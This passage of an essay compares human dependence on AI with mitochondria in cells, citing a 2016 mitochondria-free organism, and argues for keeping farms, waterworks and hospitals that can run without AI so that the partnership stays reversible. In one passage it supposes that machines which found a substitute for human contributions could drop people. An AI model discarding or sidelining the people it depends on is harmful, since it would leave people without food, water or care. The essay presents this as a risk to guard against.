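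A cell provides for only as many mitochondria as it can use. Muscle cells contain many, while human red blood cells get rid of all of theirs as they mature. Cells also break down damaged mitochondria. A union that treated people this way might feed those it needed and let the rest go without.

Even a very old dependence can end. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that appears to have no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. It gets energy in other ways, and genes it acquired from bacteria apparently took over the last essential function of its mitochondria. Machines that found a substitute for what people contribute could drop people in the same way.

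Unlike mitochondria, which can no longer survive outside the cell, people can foresee losing their independence and refuse it. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists too little reversibility among the dangers to coexistence. For basic needs, reversibility would mean keeping farms, waterworks and hospitals that could run without AI, and training enough people to run them. A country would pay for this backup every year and might never use it, but its people could leave the partnership and still have food, water and medical care.
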